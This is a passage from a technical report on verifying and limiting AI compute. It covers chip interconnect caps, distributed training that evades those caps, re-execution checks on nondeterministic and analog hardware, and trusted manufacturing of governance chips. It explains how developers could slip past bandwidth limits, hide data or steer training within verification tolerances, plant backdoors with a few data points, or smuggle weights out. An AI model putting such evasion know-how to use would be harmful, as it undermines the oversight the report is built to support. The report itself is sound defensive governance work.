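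The last objection is that one broken unit could expose others. In the proposed encryption scheme, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key and shares that key with all its recipients. An attacker who opened one device could therefore read all the traffic of every device that sends to it, and could forge messages in their names. *Technical Options* suggests that each device occasionally sign a fingerprint of its past messages with its private key, which it never shares. This would reveal forgeries afterwards but would not stop the eavesdropping. Giving each pair of devices its own key would limit the damage to traffic addressed to the broken unit, but a chip sending the same data to many others would have to encrypt it separately for each one.

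## Limiting interconnect bandwidth and cluster size

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, whether they multiply with logic gates, electric currents or light. In today's products the data leave the chip in digital form, so a rule could limit the links between chips regardless of how the cores work. The aim would be to stop an owner from joining many small groups of chips into one large training cluster, while still allowing each group to do smaller jobs.

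### Why training needs fast links

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are the corrections that training computes for the model's weights. In tensor parallelism, chips share individual matrix multiplications and exchange partial results within every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the layers and passes its outputs to the next group. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Accelerators in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while those in different servers exchange only tens.

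Suppose a model has 250 billion weights and each gradient takes 4 bytes, so one set of gradients is a terabyte. Suppose also that the chips take 10 seconds to compute each step, then wait while they exchange the gradients.

| Link speed | Time to exchange 1 TB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB/s | 0.5 seconds | 95% |
| 100 GB/s | 10 seconds | 50% |
| 1 GB/s | 1,000 seconds | 1% |

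A run that takes a month on the fastest link would take about eight years on the slowest. Real exchanges would be even slower, because the usual way of averaging gradients sends about twice their volume over each link.

### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and others proposed the "fixed set" in a 2024 study for RAND. The manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod whose chips exchange data at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a root of trust protects the pairing, and the chips disable themselves if they detect changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip.

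The limit has to apply to the pod as a whole. If each chip in a 72-chip pod could send 1 GB/s out of the pod, each could carry 1/72 of the gradients, and the exchange would take 14 seconds instead of 1,000.

A regulator also has to decide how large a set may be, and the pods that companies already build differ greatly in size. The table uses configurations from Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and assumes that training runs at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

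| Pod | Chips | Peak speed (petaflops) | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 162 | 4.9 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 230 | 3.4 years |
| Google TPU v5p | 8,960 | 4,113 | 70 days |

A fixed set the size of Google's standard pod could pass the EU's threshold in ten weeks without sending any gradients outside the set, while one the size of Nvidia's rack could not do so in a useful time. The limit therefore needs to apply to total computing performance, such as TPP summed over the set, because a limit based on chip count or each maker's definition of a pod would treat the two companies very differently.

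The United States has already tried a milder limit on links. The 2022 version of 3A090 applied only to chips with fast links, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and, according to Avraham and colleagues, coped by dropping tensor parallelism and restricting how many servers each piece of text had to be sent to. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. A fixed set would be much harder to work around because it would leave perhaps a few hundredths or thousandths of the H800's bandwidth, and the limit would be enforced by hardware rather than stated on a datasheet.

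Exporters might welcome such limits. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes letting less trusted countries buy more chips if the chips have a special security certification. The features it considers include fixed sets of chips and bandwidth limits.

### Authenticated and encrypted links

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would let a regulator change the size of a group after sale. Combined with their proposal to encrypt the links, it would work roughly like this:

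1. Each chip holds a private key and a certificate. When two chips connect, each proves its identity to the other.
2. Each chip checks that the other is authorised and that the connection would not exceed the cap.
3. The chips agree on a key and encrypt everything they exchange, so a chip without the key receives only unreadable data.
4. The chips check the cap periodically. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can raise it. If the party lowers it, the chips close links until they comply.

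The same exchange could verify a cluster without limiting it. Each chip would sign a list of the chips it had connected to, and a verifier would combine the lists into a map. The map would make a developer's report of its training compute easier to check, because a missing chip would appear in its neighbours' lists.

O'Gara and colleagues define the cap as the number of chips that each chip may communicate with. That would not work for TPUs, because Google's largest pods are three-dimensional grids in which each TPU links directly to six neighbours, however many thousands of chips the grid contains. A cap of ten neighbours would therefore not restrict the size of a pod. It would be better to give each chip a certificate naming the one group it belongs to, and to limit that group's total performance. This is an inference from how TPU pods work, and nobody has published such a design.

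The check could run in cluster-management software or on the chips and switches themselves. The software already has a map of the whole network, but the operator controls it, and different suppliers' tools would need different versions of the check. A chip or switch is harder to tamper with but has information only about the devices directly connected to it. Chips that cannot encrypt their links to one another, such as the H100, could instead challenge each other at random moments. This is less secure, because an unapproved device might use the link in the time between challenges.

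Accelerators can also exchange data through their host processors, without using the fast links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to the host connection, which would deter methods that must wait for data from other chips within every layer. The delay would do little against training that exchanges updates in the background. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system that copies each updated model from the TPUs to the host's memory and sends it over the ordinary data-centre network while the TPUs continue training. A limit on Google's chip-to-chip links would miss this traffic, so it would also have to cover the host connection or the server's network cards.

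### Training with fewer exchanges

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, does not average gradients after every step. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the groups combine the total changes. Later versions compress the changes and send them while training continues. If V is the volume of one full update, T the time for a step, H the number of steps between exchanges and k the compression factor, the link needs a bandwidth of about

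B = V / (H × T × k)

With a terabyte of gradients and 10-second steps, exchanging after every step takes 100 GB/s. Exchanging every 100 steps takes 1 GB/s, which equals the example cap. Also compressing each update a hundredfold reduces this to 10 MB/s.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used these methods in *Covenant-72B* to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run that trained a model with 10 billion weights. On standard tests, Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice as much training text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison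 is with older training methods as well as a conventional cluster.

Avraham and colleagues went further and split the model itself across the internet, so that no participant held all of it. They trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs. The machines processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in a data centre would have.

The most important results for regulation come from Google, because it has the chips to use these methods at scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits (0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes) a second, which is below the example cap. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, against 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained in the two ways averaged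 64.1% and 64.4% respectively on benchmarks. The method also works with a mixture of TPU generations, so if a limit covered only new chips, developers could make up the shortfall with old ones.

Going from one group to eight still reduces model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests a factor of about six. Longer gaps between exchanges also reduce quality. In one set of tests on slow links in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), raising the gap from 100 steps to 1,000 increased chip utilisation from 36% to 85%, but perplexity, an error measure, rose from about 19 to 28. The loss seems smaller for bigger models, though the Google paper compares against conventional training only up to 9 billion weights.

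These losses make the size of the set more important than the bandwidth outside it. Compressing more or exchanging less frequently can often offset a halving of the bandwidth. But if each set is half the size, a run of the same size needs twice as many groups, and the loss grows with the number of groups.

How much decentralised training weakens a limit depends on who is trying to get around it. *Covenant-72B* took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and Epoch AI put the largest training runs over the internet at about a thousandth of the frontier's compute. Those runs have grown by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with five for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. A state or large company that already owns the chips does not face that obstacle.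 *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own sites from communities that train over the internet. Rahman, who studied evasion directly, considers bandwidth caps a weak countermeasure and chip tracking a much stronger one.

### Who controls the links

Each large accelerator maker connects its chips differently, so a rule about links would need a separate implementation for each maker. We infer possible locations for a check from how the networks work.

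| Link | Who controls the protocol | Where a check could sit |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Nvidia | GPUs and NVLink switches |
| Google's chip-to-chip links | Google | TPU link ports and the optical switches' controller |
| NeuronLink | Amazon | Trainium link ports, with Nitro cards at the edge of the group |
| Ethernet-based networks | standards bodies | accelerators, network cards and switches |
| UnifiedBus | Huawei | Ascend chips and Huawei's switches |

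Nvidia is in the simplest position because it makes both the chips and the switches and already encrypts the traffic in Blackwell's enclave mode. It has also begun to license NVLink to other chip makers, and Amazon has said its Trainium4 will support the link. If Nvidia added a membership check to NVLink, it might also cover some accelerators that Nvidia did not design.

Google joins blocks of 64 TPUs through optical circuit switches, in which mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. The switches never read the data, so they cannot check certificates, and the TPUs' own link ports would have to do the authentication. The mirror settings determine which blocks can form a cluster, so a protected record of them would show the size of every cluster. Google would write both the record and the port firmware, so outsiders would have to trust Google, as they do with its attestations.

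NeuronLink joins Trainium chips within a group of servers (64 chips for Trainium2), and traffic to other groups goes through Nitro cards. Each group is therefore a natural fixed set, and Amazon could limit bandwidth between groups at the Nitro cards without changing the accelerator. A buyer who installed the servers without Nitro cards would avoid the limit.

Intel's Gaudi accelerators have Ethernet ports on the chip itself, and Microsoft's Maia also uses an Ethernet-based network. An existing standard, MACsec, lets neighbouring Ethernet devices authenticate each other and encrypt their link. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published a specification in 2025 that includes keys shared by a group of devices, which is close to what a fixed set of chips needs. But because Ethernet is an open standard, a buyer can get a switch from many companies, and one that does not enforce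 the rules would still work. The accelerator or its network card is therefore a better place for the check than the switch. Photonic cards without fast links of their own would also depend on the network card.

Huawei has published the specification for UnifiedBus, so outsiders can study how its chips communicate. But Huawei still makes the chips and switches, and has no reason to build in a check for a foreign regulator. Only an agreement that China joined could change that. Even then, the other parties would probably prefer a gateway they could inspect, or recorded traffic they could check later.

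### Optical links and very large chips

Copper cables can carry data at NVLink speeds for only a few metres, which is why Nvidia puts its 72 linked GPUs in one rack. Optical links remove that restriction, so a chip's rack or room is no longer a good guide to which other chips it is linked to. An inspector would learn less from counting racks and would need to rely more on the chips' own identities.

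Most optical links today use a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light at the edge of a server. Co-packaged optics move this conversion into the same package as the switch or accelerator, which would leave no accessible electrical connection where a regulator could add a guarantee processor. A processor placed on the optical link would have to convert the light to electrical signals, check the data and convert it back, which would be expensive at terabytes a second. For these chips the encryption needs to be on the die, and makers would have to plan it years ahead.

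One advantage of co-packaged optics for a fixed set is that they could impose a bandwidth limit that is harder to remove than one in firmware. The number of fibres leaving the package is fixed at the factory, so a maker could sell a version with very few, and adding more would mean rebuilding the package.

If photonic processors one day exchange analog values directly as light, a rule would have to confine those links to an approved enclosure, for the same reason it would confine the light paths on a single board.

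A single very large chip, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, escapes any limit that counts chips or the traffic between them. A limit on the performance of each set would solve this, because it would count the wafer's performance. When Cerebras trains a large model, it keeps the weights in external memory and streams them to the wafer layer by layer, and the gradients return the same way. A regulator would have to count that memory as part of the set, because otherwise a bandwidth cap would slow even one wafer working alone. Inspectors would then need to make sure that nobody used the memory to connect several wafers.

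### Inference and lawful large users

A fixed set would barely affect simple inference. A pod generating a million tokens per second would send out only about 4 MB of text per second, less than 1% of the 1 GB/s in the example. Loading a terabyte of new weights would take about 17 minutes, an inconvenience but not a serious obstacle.

The limit would affect larger services. Many of them use one group of chips to process a user's prompt and another to generate the answer. The first group has to send the second its key-value cache, the intermediate results it stores for each token (a word or word fragment). For a model with the dimensions of *Covenant-72B*, the cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would produce 33 gigabytes, which would take 33 seconds to cross the boundary. The operator would have to keep both stages inside one pod to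 avoid this delay.

A limit that allows inference also allows some training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference, and learns from those that score well. Only updating the model needs fast links. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

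The companies that train the largest models would need permission for sets of tens of thousands of chips, which only the adjustable cap could provide. They also replace failed chips every day. O'Gara and colleagues point out that replacement is hardest in a fixed set, whose membership the manufacturer decides. An authority could approve a pool of spare chips in advance so that replacements would not have to wait for a signature. Laboratories that simulate weather or nuclear physics use the same networks, and they would need exemptions or a limit that applied only to AI accelerators.

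Some of these companies also want faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites near power plants with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would use ordinary data parallelism, so a tight cap on bandwidth between sites would force its operator to use the less efficient methods described above or ask for an exemption, whereas an operator hiding a run would already have chosen those methods.

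## Checking training runs by re-execution when hardware is not deterministic

Meters and link limits deal with the amount of computation, so they cannot show whether a developer has described it truthfully, for example whether a run used the declared data or whether a job logged as inference was really training. A verifier can test the developer's description by re-execution, repeating part of the work and comparing the results. This is easiest on chips that give the same answer every time. GPUs do so only under certain conditions, and analog cores cannot.

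### Commitments and samples

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the run itself. It would also prove little if the verifier started from different random weights, because two honest runs of the same procedure then end in different, equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out. Verifiers therefore repeat short segments:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state. It publishes a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used. The hash reveals nothing useful about a file, but the developer cannot change the file later without changing the hash.
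2. Once the hashes are public, the verifier picks segments at random.
3. The developer hands over the starting checkpoint, data and settings for each segment, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier repeats the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

A developer that learned the choice before step 1 could do honest work only in the chosen segments.

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

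1 − (1 − p)^n

As with the sealed boards, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a developer who has misreported 1% of the steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, they would take about 0.3% as much computation as the run itself. If the developer has misreported only 0.1%, the verifier needs 3,000 checks. A run ten times as long would need no more checks, because the number needed depends on the fraction of steps misreported, not on the total number of steps.

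Sampling is much weaker against a single false step. To have a 95% chance of finding one false step in 100,000, the verifier would have to repeat about 95,000 steps. This matters because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Their solution is to have many independent auditors repeat different steps until together they have covered the whole run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) instead studies how much replay a verifier can avoid by ranking segments by recorded loss and update size.

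If an auditor with enough computing power repeats a whole run and gets a different result, the auditor and the trainer can quickly find where the runs first diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) arranges the checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. The two sides compare hashes from the top down, halving the disputed part each time. With 100,000 checkpoints this takes about 17 comparisons, after which a judge repeats only one short segment.

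### Checking without trusted chips

Sampling declared segments reveals nothing about runs that the developer never declared. In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published a draft design that deals with this by recording everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. As Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes it, the system would work as follows:

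1. Network taps copy the traffic crossing the group's boundary, hash it, and send only the signed hashes to the verifier.
2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to the developer, who recomputes them to make sure that the taps are leaking nothing else.
3. The developer stores the traffic, with notes on what each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into an evaluation environment, a small isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
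5. At least three computers there repeat the work and check it against the rules. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. The environment releases a result only if they agree.

A developer that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check.

Both sides depend only on parts they can inspect, such as the splitters and one-way links, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The heavy calculations can run on ordinary, untrusted accelerators. A small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the result that the developer claimed, so a compromised accelerator cannot fake a match.

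The taps would work the same way for any accelerator, as would the gateway at the edge of a cluster described earlier. The design needs guards, cameras and a verifier who knows where all the data centres are. It is also harder to apply to training than to inference, because either the boundary would have to enclose an entire training cluster or the taps would have to cover the much faster links between chips. Cankaya aims for a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has yet built the complete system.

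The design also requires a replay to reproduce the recorded output exactly. If small differences were allowed, a developer could hide data in them, and the three computers might disagree about whether the developer had cheated.

### Why digital chips disagree

The nondeterminism comes mainly from rounding. A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

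A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units. The order in which it combines their results depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation, and the software picks a kernel according to the shape of the data. The same request may therefore get a slightly different answer if a server batches it with others instead of handling it alone. GPU models also differ in their arithmetic circuits. Donaghy and colleagues describe further differences, such as whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

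The differences are small at first. In tests of software that turns text into vectors, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing the batch size changed the outputs by about 10^-7 at 32-bit precision, about 10^-4 at 16-bit, and up to 0.03 in an 8-bit format whose scale depends on the whole batch. Such differences matter when a language model has two almost equally likely next words. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software configurations.

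Very little of this nondeterminism is truly random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical bits from repeated runs whenever the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few kernels in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a GPU gave different text. The cause is unidentified but may be a kernel of this kind.

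### Making digital runs repeatable

Early schemes compared the verifier's weights with the developer's and accepted small differences. Srivastava and colleagues report that other researchers then showed how to forge runs that passed. Srivastava's method removes the differences. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. When a result is near a rounding boundary, two GPUs might round it in opposite directions, so the trainer logs its choice and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical models. The logs were about 18 MB per step for a small language model, and the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged choices in each step.

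Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition instead. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 H100s and published a hash of the training state after every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single Nvidia or Apple GPU, or on a CPU, and compare every bit. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, and hashing added about 6 seconds to each step. Few commercial developers would accept such a slowdown. Much of it may be avoidable, since the hashing ran on the host CPU and DeepSeek says that its deterministic kernels add very little overhead.

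Less demanding methods exist for inference. Cankaya's paper shows that the developer only has to log the configuration and the batch size. A program on an ordinary processor then reproduced, bit for bit, what four types of Nvidia GPU had computed for the tested parts of a language model. The rounding errors also act as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced them. The method does not yet cover training, where some kernels still add numbers in an unpredictable order, but developers can replace those kernels with deterministic ones.

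A verifier can also accept some differences and test whether they look like those an honest provider would produce. In Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues' *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier share the random seed used to pick each token (a word or part of a word). The verifier runs the finished text through the model once and measures how far each token is from its own choice. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. The test could reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4 bits.

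| Method | What has to match | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | every bit | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor | three Nvidia GPUs |
| Fixed order of operations (Donaghy and colleagues) | every bit | about 5 times the training time, plus hashing | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors |
| Kernels that ignore batch size | every bit | about 20% on matrix multiplication | one GPU type at a time |
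| Logged settings and emulation (Cankaya) | every bit | almost none for the developer, slow replay for the verifier | four Nvidia GPUs, inference only |
| Shared random seed (*DiFR*) | more than 98% of tokens | none for the provider, one fast pass for the verifier | Nvidia GPUs, inference only |

*Vosti* (2026) formally defines deterministic inference and describes a system that meets the definition at close to normal speed on some workloads. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text normally, rechecks it in a fixed order, and rolls back whenever the results differ.

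None of these methods has a published test on TPUs or Trainium. A TPU may be easier to replay than a GPU because its grids always add numbers in the same order. This is an inference from the design, and the compiler could still split the work differently for different batch sizes. Now that Google sells TPUs, a verifier who did not know how they round could buy one and use it as the untrusted replay device in the MIRI design.

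### Noise in analog cores

A verifier can work out a digital chip's rounding errors if the developer logs the right settings, but an analog core's errors come from physical processes that no setting determines. The remedies above were all developed for digital chips, so what follows is my inference from how analog hardware works.

Some of the errors vary randomly from one reading to the next. Thermal noise is a small fluctuating voltage caused by the constant motion of electrons in resistors and amplifiers. Shot noise occurs because light and electric current arrive as separate particles, and the number that arrive in a billionth of a second varies. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count fluctuates by about √N, so a reading accurate to one part in 256 needs about 65,000 photons.

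Other errors change slowly. The conductance of a crossbar's cells drifts after the chip writes to them. In phase-change cells it falls roughly as t^-0.05, where t is the time since writing, so it would drop by about 30% between the first minute and the end of the first day. Recalibration corrects for this drift and for the effects of heat on photonic cores, so a replay a month later would use a different calibration table even on the same chip.

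Running an analog core slowly, with only a few output levels, hides most of the noise. Zhu and colleagues could sort their core's outputs into nine levels at 500 million symbols a second, with fewer than 0.01% in the wrong level. That would be good enough for many uses, but the example chip with five cores produces 1.28 trillion outputs a second, so the same error rate could mean up to 128 million wrong outputs a second.

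Training makes small differences larger because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even the tiny discrepancies between digital chips can add up to a noticeably different model. If a difference grew by 1% per step, one that started at 10^-7, about the size of a 32-bit rounding difference, would reach 0.2% after 1,000 steps. One that started at 0.1%, which is more plausible for an analog core, would reach 0.2% after 70 steps. An analog core also adds new noise at every step.

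A digital replica cannot match such a run bit for bit. It can calculate the exact products, but the original result also contains noise that nobody recorded, and a second run on the original chip would contain different noise.

### What a verifier could do about noise

The simplest option is to repeat only one or a few steps from a committed checkpoint, so that noise has little time to build up. *OVIG* (2026) does something similar for digital chips by comparing gradients and accepting differences within a range measured on honest runs. Analog training would need much more storage. A developer using digital chips can keep an occasional checkpoint and recompute the ones in between, as with Open-1B, which saved one every 100 steps. A developer using analog chips cannot recreate a lost checkpoint exactly and would have to keep the checkpoints at both ends of every segment the verifier might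 choose. For a model with 70 billion weights, one checkpoint can take up 840 GB (three 4-byte numbers per weight, since the training method usually stores two extra numbers for each). If a step takes 10 seconds, an hour of checkpoints would fill about 300 TB. The verifier could keep storage near that level by choosing steps every hour and letting the developer delete the other checkpoints.

Comparing distributions requires less data than comparing individual values. The verifier computes the exact products digitally and averages the error over many outputs. If the noise on each output is 1%, averaging 900 of them reduces it to about 0.03%, so a consistent error of 0.1% would stand out. The example chip produces 900 outputs in less than a nanosecond. This test would expose a developer who used different weights or a lower precision throughout, but not one who altered a few individual values.

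The developer could also record the ADC outputs. The verifier could then treat them as given, repeat all the digital steps exactly, and test only the multiplications statistically. The example chip's ADCs produce 1.28 TB a second (5 cores × 256 one-byte outputs × 1 billion per second), as much data as the chip takes in. One 10-second training step would produce 12.8 TB per chip, or 128 PB on 10,000 chips. If the verifier could not recompute the inputs, the developer would have to record them too, which would double these figures. The developer would need to store the data even if it published hashes, because it could not regenerate the data later.

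Recording random samples takes far less storage. The card could hold the latest 10 milliseconds of outputs, about 12.8 GB, in a buffer, and an unpredictable signal from the verifier would determine whether that window is saved or overwritten. The 3,000 windows required by the sampling formula would take up about 38 TB for the whole cluster, and a single GPU could recompute each window in a few milliseconds. The verifier would have to trust the controller to save the real outputs. Otherwise, the chip would have to hash all 1.28 TB of outputs per second before each choice to save or overwrite.

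A regulator could instead require deterministic digital logging at points where there is less data. The developer would log the order of the training data, the random seeds, the calibration tables and the gradients after the chips have added them together. It would also have to run every digital stage repeatably. In the earlier example of a model with 250 billion weights, the combined gradients total a terabyte every 10 seconds across the cluster. The verifier would then have to compare results after a full forward and backward pass, so the tolerance would have to cover the noise from every layer.

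The replay computers should be digital whichever of these options the verifier chose. If the three computers in MIRI's evaluation environment all used the same exact arithmetic and the same recorded outputs, they would reach the same verdict, whereas analog computers would each add their own noise and might disagree about a borderline case.

Cryptographic proofs, which MIRI's draft lists as a later replacement for the evaluation environment, would not remove the problem, because they show that a result follows exactly from a calculation, and an analog result does not. They are also still slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours for one inference with a 70-billion-weight model.

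### How much room a tolerance leaves

A test with a tolerance can pass a dishonest segment or fail an honest one. If an honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing, a verifier who checks 3,000 segments has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same formula that gives the chance of detection. Repeating the check would not clear the developer, because the unusual noise is in the result the developer committed to. Cankaya warns in an overview that an agreement could collapse if verifiers treated every malfunction as cheating, but that routinely excusing malfunctions would weaken deterrence. For analog chips, the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures are normal.

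Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets a cheater deviate further without being caught. One way to measure this is to calculate how much information the accepted differences could carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre inside the model's answers. The range of answers that the verifier would accept as honest limits how much information the attacker can hide. For a model with 30 billion weights, the paper's test reduced that amount to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise hide, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200.

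The same calculation gives a much worse result for an analog core. If the verifier accepts an 8-bit output that is off by one level either way, each output has three acceptable values and can carry log2(3), or about 1.6, bits of hidden data. At 1.28 trillion outputs a second, that is about 250 GB per second per chip. Most of this data could not leave the building, because later layers would scramble it and the network carries much less. The verifier should therefore measure the tolerance at the network tap to assess the risk of smuggling.

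For a developer trying to steer a training run, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Honest noise partly cancels out, so over 10,000 steps it moves a weight about 100 times as far as the noise in one step, while errors of the same size that always pushed the same way would move it 10,000 times as far. The verifier should therefore check whether the errors average to zero, as well as whether each one is small. A sample of 900 steps could reveal a steady push of about a tenth of the noise, but a developer who stayed just below that could still move the weight about ten times as far as honest noise would over the 10,000 steps.

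Srivastava and colleagues analyse a smaller version of this problem for digital chips. A trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could choose the direction of the few roundings that the auditor would copy. With 25 such choices in a step, about 33 million results are possible, but all come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer could not use them to plant a backdoor of its choice.

A more practical approach is to cheat on purpose and measure what the test misses. Karvonen and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that used a compressed model, a wrong random seed or a slightly altered sampling temperature, which controls how varied the text is. When the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the accepted range widened, and for one model the test had trouble detecting the smallest change. The test worked well again when both sides used the same type of GPU. A regulator could run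 the same experiment on analog chips by lowering the precision or skipping work in small steps until the test no longer detected the change. The largest undetected saving would show how much room was left for cheating.

Analog chips differ from one another more than GPU types do, so a single tolerance for all of them would be very wide. A separate tolerance for each chip would be narrower, but an owner planning to cheat could overheat or miscalibrate a chip before its noise is measured to get a wider tolerance. The manufacturer should therefore measure each chip's noise before selling it, and the verifier should inspect the chip if its noise later increases by a large amount.

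## Manufacturing governance circuitry that several parties can trust

Permits, location pings, protected meters and sealed enclosures all rely on a small security chip that holds a key and follows a published design. A verifier checking its signature has to trust that the foundry built the chip as designed and that nobody else holds the key, which is much harder when the foundry is in a rival country.

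### How an attacker could compromise the chip

An attacker could alter the design before it reaches the foundry. Chip designers buy circuit blocks from other companies and use commercial software to turn their code into a physical layout, so a supplier or a software tool could add a hidden function, as could an employee. Much hardware security research assumes that the designer is honest, but Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier in another country might have to distrust the designer as well.

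The masks, the stencils used to print each layer of a chip, are another target. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes how someone who intercepts the layout file, or a single foundry employee, could insert a hidden change, called a hardware Trojan, by replacing a few logic cells with others from the same library. A dishonest foundry could also leave the layout untouched and change the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts.

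Someone could swap the chips after manufacture. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) cites a 2012 US Senate investigation that identified over 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in military systems, including mission computers for fighter jets.

A leaked key makes a chip's attestations untrustworthy, even if the chip has no flaws. A factory that installs the keys could keep copies and use them to sign false attestations from anywhere. Verifiers can revoke a stolen key once they discover the theft, but no one can remove a hardware Trojan from a chip after it is made.

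### Why rivals would not accept each other's chips

Governments already vet the makers of their own sensitive chips. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* reports that 16 of the 82 suppliers in a US Defense Department programme were accredited for foundry services in early 2024. That accreditation would not reassure China, which would suspect American foundries of cooperating with American intelligence agencies. The United States would similarly suspect Chinese foundries. Ordinary testing could not resolve these suspicions, because a hardware Trojan can stay dormant until it receives a particular input.

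*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and finds that none is sufficient by itself. It recommends layers of checks by neutral third parties, with the strictest checks for the most important chips.

### The case for older processes

The parties would have little choice of foundry for the most advanced chips. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) note in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that the cost of leading-edge factories forces even nation states to outsource. But many foundries in the United States, Europe, China, Taiwan and elsewhere offer mature nodes, the processes at about 28 nanometres and above.

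A security chip can use a mature process node because it does little computation. At 40 nanometres, a foundry can fit close to a million logic cells into a square millimetre, about a hundred times as many as Petrie's signature circuit needs. Mature nodes also have larger features, which are easier to see under a microscope.

A commercial chip already comes close to this approach. *Baochip-1x*, a post on hardware designer Andrew Huang's bunniestudios blog, describes a mostly open security chip that TSMC makes at 22 nanometres, slightly below the usual cutoff for a mature node.

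### From design to finished device

The following procedure might be acceptable to several governments. Most of the steps come from published proposals, but their order is inferred, and nobody has yet carried out the whole procedure.

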